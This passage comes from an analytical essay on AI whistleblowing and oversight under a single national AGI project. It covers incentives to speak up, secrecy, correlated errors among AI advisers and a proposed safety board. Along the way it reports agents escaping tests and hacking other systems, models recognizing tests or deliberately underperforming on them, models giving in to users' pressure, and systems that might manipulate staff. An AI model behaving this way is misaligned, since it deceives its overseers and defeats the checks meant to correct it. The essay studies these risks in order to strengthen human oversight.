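As a result, a company where people speak freely can look worse than one where they are afraid. Suppose that 100 employees at each of two companies have a serious concern. At the first, 60 of them raise it, and one in ten of those disputes becomes public. At the second, only 10 raise it, and three in ten become public because managers handle them badly. Newspapers would report six disputes at the first company and three at the second, although staff at the first spoke up six times as often. (The numbers are invented,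 but Edmondson found the same problem in hospitals, where better-led units reported more errors.)

Resignations are also a poor measure of a company's problems. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, some of them over ethical concerns, but their reasons varied. OpenAI and Anthropic may account for many cases because they have more problems than other companies, or because their staff think more about safety and feel freer to talk about it.

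Reports of incidents have a similar bias, and regulators may be adding to it. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Commission has good reason to investigate, but it would not be investigating a company that had kept a similar escape secret.

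## What would carry over to a single AGI project

Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic, tell millions of people why, and still hope to find work at another AI company. If a single secret project did all of the country's most advanced AI development, he would have had no other company to go to and could not have told the public what worried him. Centralization and secrecy can exist separately. The Apollo-style program that Chessen and Martell propose would be national but not secret, and several private companies could each work in secret.

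| Mechanism | What one project would change | What secrecy would change |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | No domestic competitors left to criticize it | Academics, reporters and most of Congress cannot see the work |
| Divided knowledge | Former competitors can pool what they know | Compartments divide it again |
| Costly speech | A dismissed researcher has no other employer in the field | Speaking to outsiders may be a crime |
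| Schedule pressure | Domestic racing ends, but a foreign rival remains | Few people can question what leaders believe about the rival |
| Trust in secret evidence | Little | Leaders can assume that a critic lacks the decisive facts |

Each company now has test results that the others have not seen. Merging the companies into a single project would let one team read all the results, but compartmentalizing the project for secrecy would undo much of this benefit.

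A single project could do much to discourage employees from speaking up, even without secrecy. The engineer in the earlier example spoke up at an ordinary company because it was worth $40,000 to her and her expected cost was $20,000. At a single project that wasn't secret, speaking up might be worth just as much to her, since she could still show her evidence to outside experts. But if losing her job meant leaving the field, her expected cost would rise to $65,000, and she would stay silent.

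### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, argued in April 2025 that secrecy is the greater danger. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer while using it to build more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether those systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

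He thinks officials would bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak. And a president who had known about the project from the start would see a whistleblower as a traitor, not as a source of new information.

Kokotajlo once favored secrecy because he feared that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard anyway, and that China would find out through spying even if the American public did not. Under his proposal, companies would still protect a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. But they would publish what their best internal systems can do and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those systems. They would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Employees could criticize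 the safety case in public without asking permission.

The essay is a forecast and offers no data on how secret projects make decisions. Its comparison with the fear of igniting the atmosphere only partly supports the forecast, because the physicists who settled that question in secret got it right. But they had equations for the energy gained and lost, and Kokotajlo expects arguments about AGI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation. Openness alone did not prevent the Challenger disaster, but his remedy goes further, because researchers who had asked for access to a model would presumably study it. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions.

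His argument applies equally to a private company that hides its best model, so it is an argument against secrecy but doesn't settle how many projects there should be.

### What consolidation could improve

Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous system, and that one such mistake is enough for a disaster. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project with equally good judgment. By this measure, consolidation would be safer unless it raised the single project's chance of error above 41 percent. The advantage shrinks if the companies would all make the same mistake, perhaps because they trust the same faulty test. It also shrinks if a foreign rival runs the same risk, which raises the two figures to 47 and 19 percent.

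A single project could also set a uniform safety standard. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project would have no domestic competitor to justify such an exception, and one order could stop all of its training. A competing company can also hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't make the other companies wait.

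Hadshar and Davidson add in their Forethought note that combining the companies' computers might speed up American development, and that a larger lead over China would let the United States slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. But the lead might not grow. China could respond by merging its own efforts, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The merged American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, and teams inside it might race one another.

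Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version in which several governments would share control. Its nine founding members would include the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, and every founder could use switches to shut down the data centers. According to the note, a temporary monopoly would be valuable mainly because it would give developers time to slow down, and even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

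The switches would let people outside the American chain of command act on a warning. The voting rule would be a weaker check than it seems. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not starting a training run, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could apparently approve a training run alone, within whatever safety policy the members had adopted. The note's author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing about it.

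### What consolidation could make worse

A merger would remove the critics who best understand the work. Britain's bomb scientists, who had their own project, were able to correct an American oversight. Evaluators such as METR could in principle do the same for a single project, but they would depend on one organization for all their access and could no longer compare it with others. If that organization denied them access, they would have no other frontier project to evaluate.

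Pressure from a foreign rival might also be harder to question than pressure from domestic competitors. Anyone can try a domestic competitor's latest product to judge how good it is. Leaders would learn about a Chinese project largely from intelligence reports, which few of their own safety staff could read. A tester who asked for three more months would have to argue against a threat she was not allowed to examine. The missile gap shows that leaders can badly misjudge a rival and that secret evidence can correct them. A single project would benefit from clearing some of its safety staff to see the intelligence about its rival.

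### Tests that a model can recognize

Warnings about AGI would be harder to support than warnings about bombs and shuttles. Physicists could calculate how much uranium was safe to store in a room, and engineers could measure how slowly a cold O-ring sprang back. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals. A model may also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do.

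Suppose that one in five new models is dangerous, and that a test passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. A pass should lower the estimated risk from 20 to 5 percent. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and always pass, a pass lowers the risk only to 14 percent. An engineer would then be right to doubt a good result, but she would have no physical evidence to show, such as a burned O-ring.

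Another, more encouraging difference is that AI companies already employ people to look for dangers, while most of the Chicago scientists began to organize against using the bomb only when their main work was done. A merged project would inherit many of these people but might not keep them all, since American clearances normally require citizenship and strict vetting could exclude outspoken critics. Sandia's engineers also show that a program can employ excellent safety staff for years without giving them the power to change anything.

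The third difference is that AI systems would do much of the research. Fewer employees would then see each result, so fewer could object to it. Leaders might ask those same systems for a second opinion.

### When the advisers are copies

Thirty copies of one model can look like a large committee. How much they add depends on how far they make the same mistakes. If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent advisers:

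*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured *r* using 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models, which were asked to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. For two answers from the same model, *r* was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent advisers. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. When the copies debated, the spread of their answers shrank by 93 percent, but the error they shared stayed the same. A director watching such a debate would therefore learn almost nothing from the copies' growing agreement.

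Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

| Study | Advisers | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8. The three leading models' majority vote was still slightly more accurate than the larger panel's, so the added independence did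 not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine models agreed on about a third of the items in one test and were right on 91 percent of these. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed. The nine models were worth about two independent judges, while panels of people were worth roughly four to six. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting. The errors of older models from three companies had a correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

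The problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people will rely more on AI to check AI even as the models' mistakes become more alike.

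These studies used estimates, forecasts and comparisons of text, and none had models assess whether a new AI system was safe. Still, they suggest that a single project would lose little by having only its own models to consult, because competing companies' models already resemble one another, and that it would lose much more by having fewer people.

### Do AI advisers stand their ground?

An adviser that sees a danger also has to keep saying so when the boss disagrees. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put questions to eight models and then had a simulated user push a particular answer three times. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models gave in on 1.3 percent of easily checked facts and 29.7 percent of logic puzzles that were hard to check. They endorsed the user's preference in 77 percent of conversations about personal choices. Emotional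 appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the claim.

Models gave in on hard puzzles mostly when they could not solve them. They did so in 35.5 percent of conversations about those puzzles, compared with 3.5 percent for puzzles they could solve. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason as long as possible, neither gave in on any puzzle. But a director's claim that a system is safe enough to train further can't be checked against a known answer. Like the hard puzzles, it is difficult to check, and like the personal choices, it is partly a matter of which risks to accept.

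AI agents can also withhold dissent in groups. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents told their group with their private answers. Agents often stated the majority's view after giving a different answer in private. Telling them to value cohesion made this more common, and telling them to be honest made it less common.

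Mansuri and colleagues also worked out how much withholding a group can tolerate before discussion stops rescuing it from a wrong majority. The limit is

*g* / (*g* + *a*)

where *g* measures how readily agents who see dissent move to the right answer, and *a* is the chance that an agent who goes along with the majority also adopts its view in private. If *g* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover only while agents withhold less than about 55 percent of their dissent. Reasoning models withheld less than others, but they adopted the majority's view so readily that they stayed above their own limit under every instruction tested. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and keep back evidence against it. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model that can check a claim by itself, but not one that needs facts another agent holds.

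Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of AI agents 65 hidden profiles, tasks in which members must pool facts they hold separately to find the right answer. The groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. Larger groups did worse, though a simple set of rules for sharing facts helped considerably. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. With all the facts, 73 percent of the GPT-4.1 agents and 60 percent of the people chose correctly. When the facts were divided, 23 percent of the agents and 39 percent of the people chose correctly after discussion. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

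These findings suggest that a compartmentalized project could let one AI system read every team's results and look for connections that no employee has enough access to find. This would help the project combine facts, the step that secrecy damages most. But security officers would object to putting every secret in one place, and the AI might be a copy of the system whose safety is in question. An older, well-understood model would be safer, even if it missed more connections.

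### What a second route is worth

In the earlier illustration, a warning had to get through six steps, from someone noticing a danger to leaders acting on it. The table varies that illustration to compare possible improvements. Each step succeeds 80 percent of the time unless the table gives another figure.

| Arrangement | Chance that a warning gets through |
|---|---|
| One route | 26% |
| One route, with a single step improved to 95% | 31% |
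| One route, with all six steps improved to 95% | 74% |
| Two wholly independent routes | 46% |
| Two routes that lead to the same director (steps 5 and 6 shared) | 42% |
| Two routes that also rely on the same analysis (steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 shared) | 36% |
| One route, with five steps at 95% but a director who believes only 20% of sound warnings | 15% |

A second route inside a single project would usually share its director and often its test results, so it would be worth less than a separate organization with its own tests. Improving every step helps most but is hardest to do. The last row resembles what happened with Challenger. A secret project that let its staff speak freely but taught its leaders to discount anyone without the latest intelligence could end up in the same position.

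### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed safeguards in case the United States centralizes AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Her proposal, which draws partly on interviews with experts, covers nearly every step.

Urgent findings would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk team, and could reach the president directly. The proposal is modeled on CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Sending a warning to all recipients at once gives managers less chance to soften it on the way up.

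Staff with less urgent concerns could use a dissent process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, with panels, appeals and surrogates for people who want to stay anonymous. The panel members might come from the auditors. The process would have to resolve the disagreement, not just produce a reply.

Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a compartmentalized project. If only four people have seen a test result, an objection based on it must have come from one of them, even if the surrogate presents it. The surrogate would protect people best in a project that shared its results widely. In a secret project, a rule against removing anyone's clearance while their objection was pending might protect them more.

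Any member of the technical staff could also ask a designated official to halt a training run immediately. That official would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever requested the halt would have to justify it to the auditors and the risk team within the hour, and the board would decide on any long pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy or disgruntled employee could use safety as a pretext for sabotage. Staff could instead be limited to requesting a pause, and reviewers would have to answer quickly. That might be too slow, since nobody knows how quickly a system could escape control. She considers letting staff pause a run immediately the most cautious choice, and would require senior approval after the first hour to limit the damage. This seems right if pauses are rare. A saboteur who stopped a run for an hour every day would take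 up about 4 percent of the project's time, plus restart time, and would soon attract attention. The greater risk may be that frequent false alarms lead everyone to treat a pause as a nuisance.

The board is the most important part of the design. Congress would give it legal power to block a large training run or the internal use of a new model. Its members would be civilians with expertise in AI risk. It could be modeled on the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, whose members need Senate approval, but that board can only make recommendations. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority vote. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe.

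A supermajority rule also makes it easier for a minority to stop a dangerous step. Suppose the board has seven members, and each has a 50 percent chance of recognizing a danger and voting no. If approval takes four votes, the board blocks the step half the time. If it takes five, three members are enough to block it, and the chance rises to 77 percent. These figures assume the members judge independently. If they all rely on one safety case written by the project's own staff and checked by its own models, they may all miss the same flaw, and the voting rule will hardly matter. The board would therefore need its own testers, and ideally some members who had never worked for the project.

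Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can write a watertight safety case for a very advanced system before training it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. She also expects that when tests are inconclusive, fear of a foreign rival will tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. She wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that concern about competitors could affect how much risk its members tolerate. They would have the authority to say no, but would have to use it repeatedly, perhaps for months at a time, while reading intelligence reports that China was catching up.
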